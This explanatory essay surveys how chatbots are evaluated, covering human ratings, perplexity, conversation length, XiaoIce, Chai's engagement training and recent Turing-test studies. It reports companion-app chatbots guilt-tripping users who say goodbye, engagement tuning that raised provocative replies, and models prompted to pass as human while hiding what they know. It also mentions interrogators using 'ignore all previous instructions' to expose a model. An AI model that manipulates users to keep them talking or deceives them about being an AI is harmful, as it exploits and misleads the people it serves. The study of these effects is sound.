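|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, whole conversation | Score eight qualities from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 1–3 |
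| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of two conversations on eight qualities | 4.4 | 0–2 |
| Scale, each reply | Score every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | 19.9 | 1–5 |
| ABC-Eval | Answer yes or no about every reply | 15.2 | 0–6 |

The time for ABC-Eval covers the shorter list of labels that the researchers ended up recommending. Pairwise choice did worst here, contrary to Li and colleagues' hopes. This might be because Finch and colleagues asked about eight qualities at once and allowed the answer "neither", whereas Li and colleagues forced a choice on one carefully worded question.

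The undergraduates tended to give their own conversations lower ratings when the chatbot's replies were labeled as ignoring the user, misreading their feelings, repeating or contradicting earlier remarks, or violating common sense. The label for wrong or invented facts separated all six pairs of chatbots, so the chatbots clearly differed in accuracy, but it did little to predict the students' ratings. A student who doesn't notice an invented fact has no reason to give the conversation a lower rating. If the same holds for other users, a language model could become much more knowledgeable without getting better ratings.

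The study covered only four chatbots, all from 2022 or earlier, so newer systems may well show a different pattern. Finch and colleagues thought the single score might still be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and recommended counting errors alongside it to find out what a chatbot does well or badly.

### Meena and perplexity

Whether judges agree is a separate question from whether their ratings rise as the underlying language model improves. The strongest early evidence that ratings do rise came from Google. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

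To compute a chatbot's sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), raters first judge whether each reply makes sense in context. If it does, they also judge whether it is specific. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to someone who loves tennis, but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks equally well. An enthusiastic mention of Roger Federer counts as specific. SSA is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

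The second question, whether a reply is specific, keeps a chatbot from scoring well with generic replies. Adiwardana and colleagues built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a chatbot based on a language model. None of the program's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

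For the main comparison, people chatted freely with each system for at least 14 turns, about 100 times per system in most cases. These were the results, in percent:

| Speaker | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 75 | 86 |
| Meena, full version | – | – | 79 |
| Meena, base version | – | – | 72 |
| Mitsuku | 72 | 40 | 56 |
| DialoGPT | 57 | 39 | 48 |
| XiaoIce | 45 | 17 | 31 |

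Meena beat Mitsuku, the five-time Loebner winner, by 23 points on the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). However, Google's volunteers used the free version on Mitsuku's website, which its makers said was not the version that had competed. The low score of XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, shows how narrow SSA is. Its designers aimed for empathy and long-term attachment, and volunteers reported that it had personality, but SSA doesn't measure any of these qualities.

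Google's researchers then compared SSA with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text that it has not seen in training. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word or word fragment in a test text of *N* such pieces, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. The best version of Meena reached 10.2, which means its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely pieces of text. A computer can calculate perplexity without human judges.

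Across versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training, perplexity explained 93% of the variation in SSA (*R*² = 0.93). Lower perplexity went with more sensible and specific replies. The researchers suggested that lowering perplexity further might be enough to reach a human-level SSA of 86%, but they didn't know whether the trend would continue. If it did, someone who could predict the perplexity of future models could also predict what people would think of their conversation.

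This correlation, like the 0.66 for the Alexa socialbots, is between averages for whole systems. Individual raters were far less consistent. When five people labelled the same reply, they agreed 76% of the time on whether it made sense, but two raters who called 70% of replies sensible at random would agree 58% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Averaging enough noisy judgements can still produce a stable score. When the researchers repeated the whole evaluation of their best model seven times, the SSA from free conversations varied by only about one percentage point.

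Perplexity doesn't fully account for the scores, however. The base version of Meena scored 72% and the full version 79%, which closed half the gap to the human score. The gain came from a filter and from better tuning of how the program picks its replies, with no improvement in how well the language model predicts text.

The correlation also covers a single family of models trained on the same data, and it might be weaker across models from different laboratories. Their perplexities are often not comparable, because each model may divide text into different pieces. Perplexity has no meaning for a hand-written program such as Mitsuku.

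### Kuki against BlenderBot

The live-streamed contest of 2020 seemed to show the opposite, since viewers preferred Mitsuku, by then renamed Kuki, to Facebook's BlenderBot. BlenderBot generates its replies with a large language model, while Kuki relied largely on rules its developer had written by hand. Finch and colleagues describe the first BlenderBot as having surpassed Meena in earlier tests. Meena had previously beaten Mitsuku, so the three results form a cycle.

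The circle is easier to understand given who ran each test. Google ran the comparison that Meena won, Kuki's owner organised the contest that Kuki won, and Facebook ran its own tests of BlenderBot. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced BlenderBot, used ACUTE-Eval as its main evaluation. Who runs a test can matter even if no one cheats, because the organiser also chooses the question, the audience and the version of the rival.

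The vote was also unusual because the audience watched two programs talk to each other. Li and colleagues had already found that conversations without a human can be misleading. In their study, a chatbot from the company Hugging Face came fourth of seven when judges read its conversations with people, but last when they read conversations the chatbots had held with themselves, because it began repeating itself without a human partner. BlenderBot may have had a similar problem against Kuki, although nobody tested this. The vote is therefore weak evidence about which program people would have preferred to talk to.

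A small trial at Emory gives a less partisan comparison between scripts and language models, because the researchers had reason to hope the scripts would win. Before their main study, Finch and colleagues had ten students hold typed conversations with six chatbots and rate each conversation from 1 to 5. Two systems built on the language model BlenderBot averaged 4.1 and 3.8, while Emora, the university's own largely scripted Alexa Prize winner, averaged 3.3. With only ten conversations per system, the 0.8 gap between the top system and Emora could be partly luck.

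The two lowest scores in that trial went to DukeNet (1.9), which was designed to use knowledge, and CEM (1.1), which was designed to show empathy. Both had done well in published tests of single replies. In a 30-turn conversation, CEM kept offering cheerful encouragement whatever the student said. When asked what it did for work, it replied that it was sure the student would do great.

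## Is a longer conversation a better one?

Amazon had to ask customers for ratings, and many didn't give one. Conversation length is easier to collect, because a server can record it every time and nobody has to interpret a rating scale. It also seems like a fair sign of quality, since people can stop talking to a chatbot that bores them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes that users who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and are more likely to come back.

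But people also leave because dinner is ready or because they have got what they wanted, and some conversations are long because they went badly. Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) studied 8,650 conversations with one of the 2021 Alexa Prize finalists in *Let's Chat*. In 38.9% of them, the customer said "Alexa" at least once, often to get the socialbot's attention after an unsatisfactory reply. Each such attempt adds turns. The customers' median remark was only three words long, compared with 21 for the socialbot.

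### Mean, median and the 20-minute mark

The median customer conversation with Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's 2020 socialbot, lasted 2 minutes and 16 seconds, but one in ten lasted longer than 12 minutes and 55 seconds, according to Paranjape and colleagues. The Grand Challenge required 20 minutes, so the median was about a ninth of the required length and the 90th percentile was almost two-thirds of it.

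An average can hide just as much. Take two imaginary socialbots with 100 conversations each:

| | Socialbot A | Socialbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 of 5 minutes | 80 of 1 minute, 20 of 21 minutes |
| Mean duration | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Median duration | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Share lasting 20 minutes | 0% | 20% |

A company that worries about customers giving up at once would prefer A. Someone forecasting the Alexa Prize would prefer B.

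The mean does set a limit on the share of long conversations. If a share *s* of them last at least 20 minutes, those alone contribute 20*s* minutes to the mean, so

*s* ≤ mean duration / 20 minutes

If two-thirds of conversations last at least 20 minutes, the mean must be at least 13 minutes and 20 seconds. The 2017 winner averaged 10:22 in its final, too low to pass under the later rules. The 2021 winner averaged 14:14, which doesn't show whether it would have passed, because anywhere from none to 71% of its conversations could have reached 20 minutes.

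In text apps, mean conversation length can be nearly useless. Irvine and colleagues work for or with Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. On one day in October 2022, the app hosted 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Among the long conversations, the number with *n* messages fell roughly in proportion to *n*^−1.8. Such a distribution has no finite mean (the exponent would have to be steeper than −2), so a few very long conversations can determine the average of any sample. The researchers therefore averaged only the conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes the figure steadier, but a chatbot that stretched a 90-message conversation to 150 messages would tend to lower its score, because that conversation would no longer count.

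Conversation length depends as much on who is talking as on which statistic is used. Fang (2019) reports in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* that Sounding Board, the 2017 winner, averaged 4 minutes 30 seconds with customers, less than half its time in the final. The customer average comes from a month of rated conversations and has a standard deviation of 5 minutes 18 seconds. Fang excluded conversations with fewer than three customer turns, most of which seemed to have begun because Alexa misheard a request. Including them would have lowered the average.

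A customer may never have wanted a long chat and can stop at any moment without letting anyone down. The interactors in the finals were there for a 20-minute conversation, and in 2018 the judges decided when it ended. So the length of a finals conversation is closer to a test of how long a socialbot can keep going before it becomes intolerable. How long customers stay depends much more on whether they feel like talking to a socialbot at all, so a socialbot could pass the 20-minute test in a final while most customers still left after two or three minutes.

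### Turns and ratings

Fang also found a correlation of 0.15 between the number of turns and the customer's rating across 41,076 rated conversations with Sounding Board. The number of turns therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings. The correlation was weak, but Fang found no automatic measure in earlier work on socialbots that had done better.

To improve on it, Fang labelled each turn by its "conversation act", meaning what the customer or socialbot was doing. Customers' turns had twelve possible labels, such as accepting a topic or asking a question, and the socialbot's had five. Fang then correlated the rating with the number of turns of each type, and separately with each type's share of the conversation.

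| Conversation act | Correlation of rating with number | Correlation of rating with share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer goes along with the conversation without a negative reaction | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Customer accepts a suggested topic | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Socialbot discusses a topic | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Socialbot negotiates what to talk about | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Customer rejects a suggested topic | 0.03 | −0.10 |
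| Customer shows no interest in the content | 0.03 | −0.17 |

The last two rows show the problem with raw counts. Conversations with more rejected topics had slightly higher ratings, but longer conversations contain more of everything, including rejected topics. When Fang divided the number of rejected topics by conversation length, the correlation with ratings became negative.

A model that combined the twelve customer acts predicted ratings in conversations it had not seen with a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.13 for the number of turns in the same conversations. Adding the socialbot's own acts didn't help. So customers' reactions predict ratings better than conversation length does, though even the better model explained only 7% of the variation. Some of the labels were unreliable. The classifier that judged whether a customer was interested in the content chose correctly among three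 options 58% of the time. Errors like that usually weaken a correlation, so the real link between boredom and low ratings is probably stronger than −0.17.

All of this concerns a single, largely scripted socialbot. Conversation length might be more useful for comparing different socialbots, because much of the noise from individual customers averages out.

### XiaoIce

Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce is the best-known case of long conversations without especially good replies. Its developers measured success in conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges before a user stops. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that CPS rose from 5 at the launch in 2014 to 23 in 2016, and claims that this is higher than for other chatbots or even for conversations between people. Yet raters in Google's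 Meena study found only 45% of XiaoIce's replies sensible.

Google's test rated 45% of XiaoIce's replies as sensible, but the usual share was probably higher. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that most of their volunteers shared one account, which muddled the profile XiaoIce builds of each user, and that they had no clear way to erase the previous conversation from its memory. XiaoIce's developers also told them that they had reached a limited version.

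The two figures also come from different groups of people. Google's volunteers were carrying out a task, while the CPS figure is an average over active users, who had chosen to talk to XiaoIce. Someone who wants company may not mind replies that a rater would mark as nonsense.

Even the comparison of lengths is unreliable, because which conversations are counted can apparently matter as much as the difference between two chatbots. Zhou and colleagues compare XiaoIce's average of 23 turns with an average of 14.6 for the 2018 Alexa Prize. But Fang's conversations with Sounding Board averaged 22.3 customer turns after very short and unrated ones were removed.

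XiaoIce's developers treated conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn the program picks a skill, such as small talk, music or booking tickets, and then a reply. The developers wanted both choices to maximise expected CPS. For instance, XiaoIce brings up a new topic if the conversation stalls, and mostly listens if the user is absorbed in a story.

Zhou and colleagues knew that this target could mislead them. A bland question such as "what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but few people return to a chatbot that keeps asking it. They therefore averaged CPS over one to six months, so that a trick that drove people away would eventually lower the score. Useful skills can also lower CPS, because booking a ticket quickly shortens the conversation.

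That second problem is serious for anyone using conversation length to track progress. CPS stayed at 23 from 2016 to 2018, while XiaoIce began generating replies with neural networks, gained new models of users' emotions and grew from 150 million to 660 million users. Zhou and colleagues say the new task skills held the average down. If they are right, a forecaster who watched only CPS would have seen no progress for two years in a chatbot that was becoming more capable.

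XiaoIce's longest session on record lasted 29 and a half hours and 7,151 turns. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper on the system, counts such sessions as evidence of its value to users. Zhou and colleagues mention that XiaoIce now ends sessions after 30 minutes "for the sake of the user's health". These two views of very long conversations are hard to reconcile.

### Training for length

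Chai Research trained a model to pick the chatbot replies most likely to keep users talking. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had trained further on fiction. The model that picked the replies was smaller, and it learned from users' past conversations to predict whether someone would carry on after a given reply. Its training data counted a reply as good if the user sent further messages and as bad if it came right at the end of the conversation. The chatbot drafted four replies each time, and the app sent the one this model scored highest.

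The company tested this on randomly chosen groups of its users. In one experiment, with 12 million training examples, conversations were 51% longer than with the same chatbot without selection. Irvine and colleagues claim gains of up to 70%.

A separate experiment followed new users for thirty days and compared three versions of the second model. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing "retry" for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. Retention is the share of users still active on day 30. All changes are relative to no selection.

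| Replies chosen so that the user will | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that selected for continuation lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so that ordering is likely but not certain. Length and retention were still linked, since all three versions improved both, but a developer who judged them by length alone would have picked the worst one for keeping users. The company also found that artificially delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and delaying them by two seconds shortened conversations by 6%, even though the replies themselves were unchanged.

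A user who comes back has not necessarily had a good conversation, and Chai did not ask outsiders to compare the replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) did ask outsiders in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They trained similar predictors on 3.1 million replies from Facebook's BlenderBot, had the chatbot draft 20 replies at a time, and paid crowdworkers to compare the reply a predictor selected with an ordinary BlenderBot reply.

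Replies chosen as the most likely to get any answer lost slightly more comparisons than they won. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suspect that the selected replies provoked people into responding. These percentages seem to be based on only about 200 replies per version, so the rise in unfriendliness could be due to chance.

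Choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words worked much better. The selected replies' win rate was 9.5 percentage points higher than their loss rate, and the share of controversial replies halved to 8.5%. As in Fang's study, the content of people's answers was a better guide than whether they answered.

### Staying after saying goodbye

Some companion apps now prolong conversations that the user has already tried to end. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. The apps' chatbots answered 37% of the 1,200 farewells with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they had more to say.

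The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye, measured in time, messages and words, by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger accounted for the effect, not enjoyment, and people also became more inclined to stop using the app. The multiple is so large partly because most people presumably do very little after a goodbye. In the three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, so the tactic can inflate an app's average only through a minority of its conversations.

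*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study, found that participants ended up slightly less lonely, after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot each day. They also socialised slightly less with other people and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays may explain the changes in loneliness and socialising. The study still gives a reason not to treat continued use as proof of benefit, because dependence would also keep people talking.

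Conversation length is most informative when the audience stays the same, people can leave freely, and nobody has tuned the program to keep them. Even then, short conversations are better evidence of failure than long ones are of success. If most customers leave a socialbot within a minute, something is probably wrong with it, but a rise from 15 minutes to 20 could come from better conversation, a faster server or a cliffhanger. Amazon guarded against this by requiring a score of 4.0 as well as 20 minutes. A forecasting question based only on when conversations will average 20 minutes could resolve positively because a company changed how its chatbot says goodbye.

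## Have language models passed the kind of Turing test the prizes set?

In June 2014, 33% of the 30 judges at a contest in London took a chatbot called Eugene Goostman for a human. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. Each judge held five-minute typed conversations with five programs, talking to a person alongside each program. Goostman's programmers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa in Ukraine, so judges could put its odd grammar down to his English and its ignorance down to his age. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, Goostman guessed between two and four, then asked about Aaronson's job.

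Warwick took his 30% pass mark from Turing's prediction for the year 2000, which Turing did not offer as a definition of success. Other programs had already fooled more than 30% of their judges. Weintraub's fooled half in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot won 59% of 1,334 votes at a festival in 2011. Goostman itself had scored 29% with a panel of 30 in 2012, missing the pass mark by about one judge.

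In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls objecting at the time that Goostman relied on evasion. When the program couldn't give a sensible reply, which was most of the time, it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke. He thinks it contributed nothing of lasting value to AI, which seems right.

### GPT-4 against one judge at a time

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-documented tests of language models. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they put the game on a public website and recruited players through social media. An interrogator exchanged messages with a single "witness", either a person or a program, for up to five minutes and then decided which it was. They analysed 4,730 games after exclusions.

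They wrote many prompts, the instructions that a language model receives before a conversation starts. In the most successful one, they told GPT-4 to act like a sassy young person who types in lower case, makes spelling mistakes, is bad at maths and isn't really trying to convince anyone. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games with this prompt and in 6% with the worst one, though the worst was used in just 18 games. They judged real people human in 66% of games. The best GPT-3.5 prompt got 20%, slightly less than the 22% for ELIZA, a 1966 program that matches patterns in what the user types and fills in stock replies.

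These players were unpaid volunteers, and some of the human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a more controlled version for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited 500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and had each person play once. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

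Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the comparison. Interrogators judged it human 54% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from random guessing, the standard Jones and Bergen adopted. But this is well below the 67% for real people. Surprisingly, interrogators mistook a third of the real people for machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that suspicion of people grows as chatbots improve, which would lower the human score over time.

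### Choosing between a person and a program

A judge who sees only one witness at a time can call every witness human, or every witness a machine. Turing's original design prevents this because the interrogator questions a person and a machine at once and knows that exactly one is a person. Jones and Bergen used this design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer replication.

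The first two experiments used 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight five-minute rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with two witnesses in side-by-side windows and chose the one they thought was human. A program's win rate is the share of rounds in which the interrogator chose it over the real person.

The researchers tried two kinds of prompt. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it the rules and some recent news. In the persona prompt, they also asked it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the results of all these experiments, in percent.

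| Witness | 2023, one witness | 2024, one witness | Two witnesses, 5 minutes | Two witnesses, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22 | 22 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 20 | 50 | – | – |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 50 | 54 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | – | – | 21 | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | – | – | 36 | – |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | – | – | 38 | – |
| Llama 3.1, persona | – | – | 56 | 56 |
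| GPT-4.5, persona | – | – | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| Real people | 66 | 67 | – | – |

The columns aren't directly comparable. The figure for one-witness tests is how often interrogators called the system human. In two-witness tests, interrogators chose between the system and a person, and the figure is how often they picked the system as the human, so a perfect imitation would score 50%.

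Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. But a program could also pass because the interrogators were careless or there were too few games to detect a difference. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check for carelessness. Interrogators identified it far more often than chance, so they weren't just guessing.

The check doesn't fully account for the number of games, though. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific interrogators, or 42%, which is not significantly below half. The same rate over a thousand games would be a clear failure. The researchers don't claim that models robustly pass without a persona, and both models failed with the minimal prompt among the undergraduates. But a forecasting question based on this test should specify a minimum number of games, because passing is easier in a smaller experiment.

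GPT-4.5 with the persona had a win rate significantly above 50% in both groups (69% among students and 76% on Prolific), so its result doesn't depend on this loophole.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never beat people at being human, so a score above 50%, like this one, is a sign of a faulty experiment. Interrogators were in a sense telling the two apart, since anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. But the players got no feedback between rounds, so they had no way to discover this. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like. Some real people fit that idea badly, and a program may fit it better than most of them. This seems right, so the 73% is evidence of successful deception rather than of perfect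 imitation.

### Why ELIZA keeps up with GPT-4o

In the five-minute games, interrogators chose ELIZA over a person 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21% of the time, a difference well within what chance could produce. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although its 12-point lead looks more reliable when the two groups are combined.

Many judges chose ELIZA because it didn't behave like the AI systems they knew, though some may have been gullible or inattentive. One said the witness was sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. In the 2023 experiment, some interrogators thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. ELIZA is never wordy or eager to help, and it rarely makes factual claims that could be wrong. Its clumsiness would have given it away before people were used to fluent chatbots, but by 2025 it sometimes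 helped ELIZA pass as human.

In the three-party study, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were the witness's writing style, such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation. One of the more reliable reasons for picking the real human was that the witness didn't know something. A model with broad knowledge therefore has to hide some of it to pass, and the researchers had to tell GPT-4 in its prompt that it was bad at maths.

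All of this makes pass rates a poor scale of capability. On such a scale, a 2024 language model would rank level with a keyword program from the 1960s. The rates also shift by large amounts when the model stays the same:

- Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73%, and Llama 3.1 from 38% to 56%.
- Llama 3.1 with the persona won 45% of its games against students and 65% on Prolific.
- In 2023, GPT-4 went from 30% to 50% with the same prompt when the researchers increased the randomness of its word choice.

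The GPT-3.5 results show how misleading a trend line could be. With the most successful prompt of 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 14% in 28 games. A year later, with a lightly edited version of that prompt and different players, it scored 50%, and GPT-4 was not significantly better. The 2024 experiment used a version of GPT-3.5 from that January, so the model may have improved a little, but hardly enough to explain a 36-point jump. The 2023 scores alone would have suggested that the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made passing possible, which the 2024 scores don't support.

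### The objections to the claimed pass

Marcus finds the 2025 result unconvincing and credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out the problems in the fine print. He himself objects that the judges had no training, the conversations lasted only a few minutes, and the model needed coaching. He also says that ChatGPT without the persona loses to ELIZA. Without the persona, GPT-4o did lose to ELIZA by two points, but GPT-4.5 did not.

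The coaching objection is the weakest of these if the question is whether a program could have won one of the prizes. Every Loebner entrant was a character somebody had written, and Weintraub chose whimsical conversation in 1991 for much the same reason that Jones and Bergen chose a slangy introvert. Jones and Bergen add that all programs need instructions of some kind, and that a language model without any would fail trivially by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to play such a character without a prompt.

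The objection is stronger if the pass is meant to show something about the model's own abilities. The minimal prompt stated the goal, but the models still couldn't work out how to achieve it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concedes that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

Jones and Bergen also argue, less persuasively, that simple tricks can't explain a pass in the three-party test, because the program has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. But if most interrogators judge by style, a stylistic trick can still make the program seem more human. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as the program if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

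The researchers also tested longer conversations. They recruited 205 more people through Prolific, fixed every game at 15 minutes, and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The median conversation had 22 messages, up from 8. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games and Llama 3.1 won 56%, so both passed in the longer games too.

The extra time may still have helped the interrogators a little. Llama's win rate fell from the 65% it had on Prolific in the five-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is large enough to rule out chance, and the players were different people, but both are in the direction Marcus would expect. GPT-5's 59% is also well below GPT-4.5's 76% on Prolific, but the model and the game length both changed, so it is unclear which was responsible.

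Other experiments have had the opposite result. Rahimov and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf language model passed a simple version of the test but failed a stricter one. In the simple version, people chatted for two minutes in a single window. In the stricter one, testers had five minutes with a person and a program side by side, had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and could double their 50-cent fee by answering correctly. The human witness earned the same bonus, so the two people had a reason to work together. The researchers changed all these conditions at once, so it is unclear whether the money, the quiz or the second window made the difference.

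They also describe two earlier three-party studies. In one, by Temtsin and colleagues, conversations had no time limit and interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. In the other, by Restrepo Echavarría, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 WhatsApp conversations lasting about seven minutes. Both studies used models older than GPT-4.5, but prompts affect results so much that the model's age may not be the main reason for the gap. Still, the studies show that a side-by-side test isn't always easy for a language model to pass.

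Whether trained judges would do better is much less clear. In the 2023 experiment, interrogators became more accurate with practice, and those who knew something about language models did better than those who knew nothing. The later experiments found no consistent benefit from such knowledge. Participants reported their own knowledge, however, and people who say they know a lot about chatbots aren't necessarily experts at exposing them. In the three-party games, a few tactics were associated with higher accuracy, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators used them, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway. An expert panel would presumably try them in every conversation.

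Judges who can't ask questions have a harder job. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read online group discussions and tried to pick the one that humans had written. They succeeded 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people and AI models read transcripts of someone else's Turing test and judged GPT-4 more human than the actual humans. Neither is a Loebner-style test, in which the judge can follow up on a suspicious answer.

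### What the dispute is about

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the numbers. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues that whether language models have passed the Turing test is a badly formed question, because there is no single test. He would rather ask whether any system has consistently passed many such tests in front of many judges.

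Rapaport distinguishes two kinds of judge. A credulous judge is an ordinary person having a friendly conversation who doesn't notice a difference from a human or isn't looking for one. An incredulous judge is an AI expert who probes aggressively and can find the difference. By his account, language models pass every day with the first kind and fail with the second. But his description of the second kind assumes that the expert succeeds, and it would take an experiment to find out whether experts can spot a well-prompted model.

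Jones and Bergen's interrogators fall somewhere between the two. They were ordinary people, but they knew that one of the witnesses was a machine, and most made small talk while trying to identify it.

Marcus calls the Turing test a test of human gullibility. Jones and Bergen now describe it as a test of humanlikeness, and more exactly of how well a witness matches what interrogators expect of a person. Both descriptions make the result depend partly on the judge. Jones and Bergen conclude that results could change quickly as people's expectations change. A pass may therefore not be permanent, which is a problem for forecasters. If the public learns to associate lower-case slang with chatbots, the same model with the prompt that won 73% of games in 2025 could lose most of its games a few years later.

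### How close this comes to the silver medal

This table sets the Loebner contest's conditions for silver beside those of the longest test that Jones and Bergen have run.

| Condition | Loebner contest | Jones and Bergen, longest test |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Text, with a program and a person side by side | The same |
| Topic | Free in later contests | Free |
| Length | 5 minutes in 2008, 25 minutes in 2014 and 2018 | 15 minutes |
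| Judges | Four in 2014 and 2018; half were AI experts in 1998 | Paid members of the public, who also took turns as witnesses |
| Pass mark | Half the judges fooled | Win rate not significantly below half |

Language models have met the prizes' format and pass mark. They have also met the five-minute length used in 2008, but only 15 of the 25 minutes used later. Voice isn't an obstacle, because only the gold medal involved sound and pictures. None of these experiments combined a 25-minute conversation, a panel of AI experts and a recent model with a well-chosen persona. Jones and Bergen list expert judges, payment for correct answers and tests of an hour or more as future work, though Rahimov and colleagues had already tried payment.

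The judges are probably the most important of the missing conditions. If four judges decided independently and GPT-5 fooled each of them 59% of the time, as it did the public, it would fool at least two, and win silver, about 81% of the time. If it fooled each expert only 10% of the time, roughly the rate in the two studies of older models, it would win silver about 5% of the time. The published experiments don't show which figure is closer for a panel of experts.

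## How well did forecasters predict when the bars would be cleared?

Turing made the first dated forecast. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a program would escape detection by an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He expected the computer to have about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or roughly 125 megabytes.

Turing was about right on the hardware, since ordinary home computers had roughly the memory he predicted by 2000. The programs took longer. Weintraub's program fooled five of ten judges in 1991, but only on a topic he had picked himself. In free five-minute conversations, Elbot fooled 25% of judges in 2008 and Eugene Goostman fooled 33% in 2014. If Goostman's result counts, programs met Turing's prediction 14 years late. With only 30 judges, though, the margin of error on Goostman's score is about 17 percentage points either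 way. Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment is much better evidence and used Turing's side-by-side format. By that standard, programs met his prediction up to 25 years late.

Turing's error could be smaller than it appears, because he forecast what people would be able to build, and a suitable program may have existed before anyone tested it properly. He also gave no probability, so his forecast can't be given a Brier score. Later forecasters did give probabilities, but mostly for events that required somebody to hold a contest and declare a result.

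### Forecasts about the prizes

Several of these forecasts come from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The question *Will Amazon award a $1M "Alexa Prize" for a chatbot in 2017?* covered the first round of Amazon's contest. Two others, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* and *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), concerned the Loebner standard.

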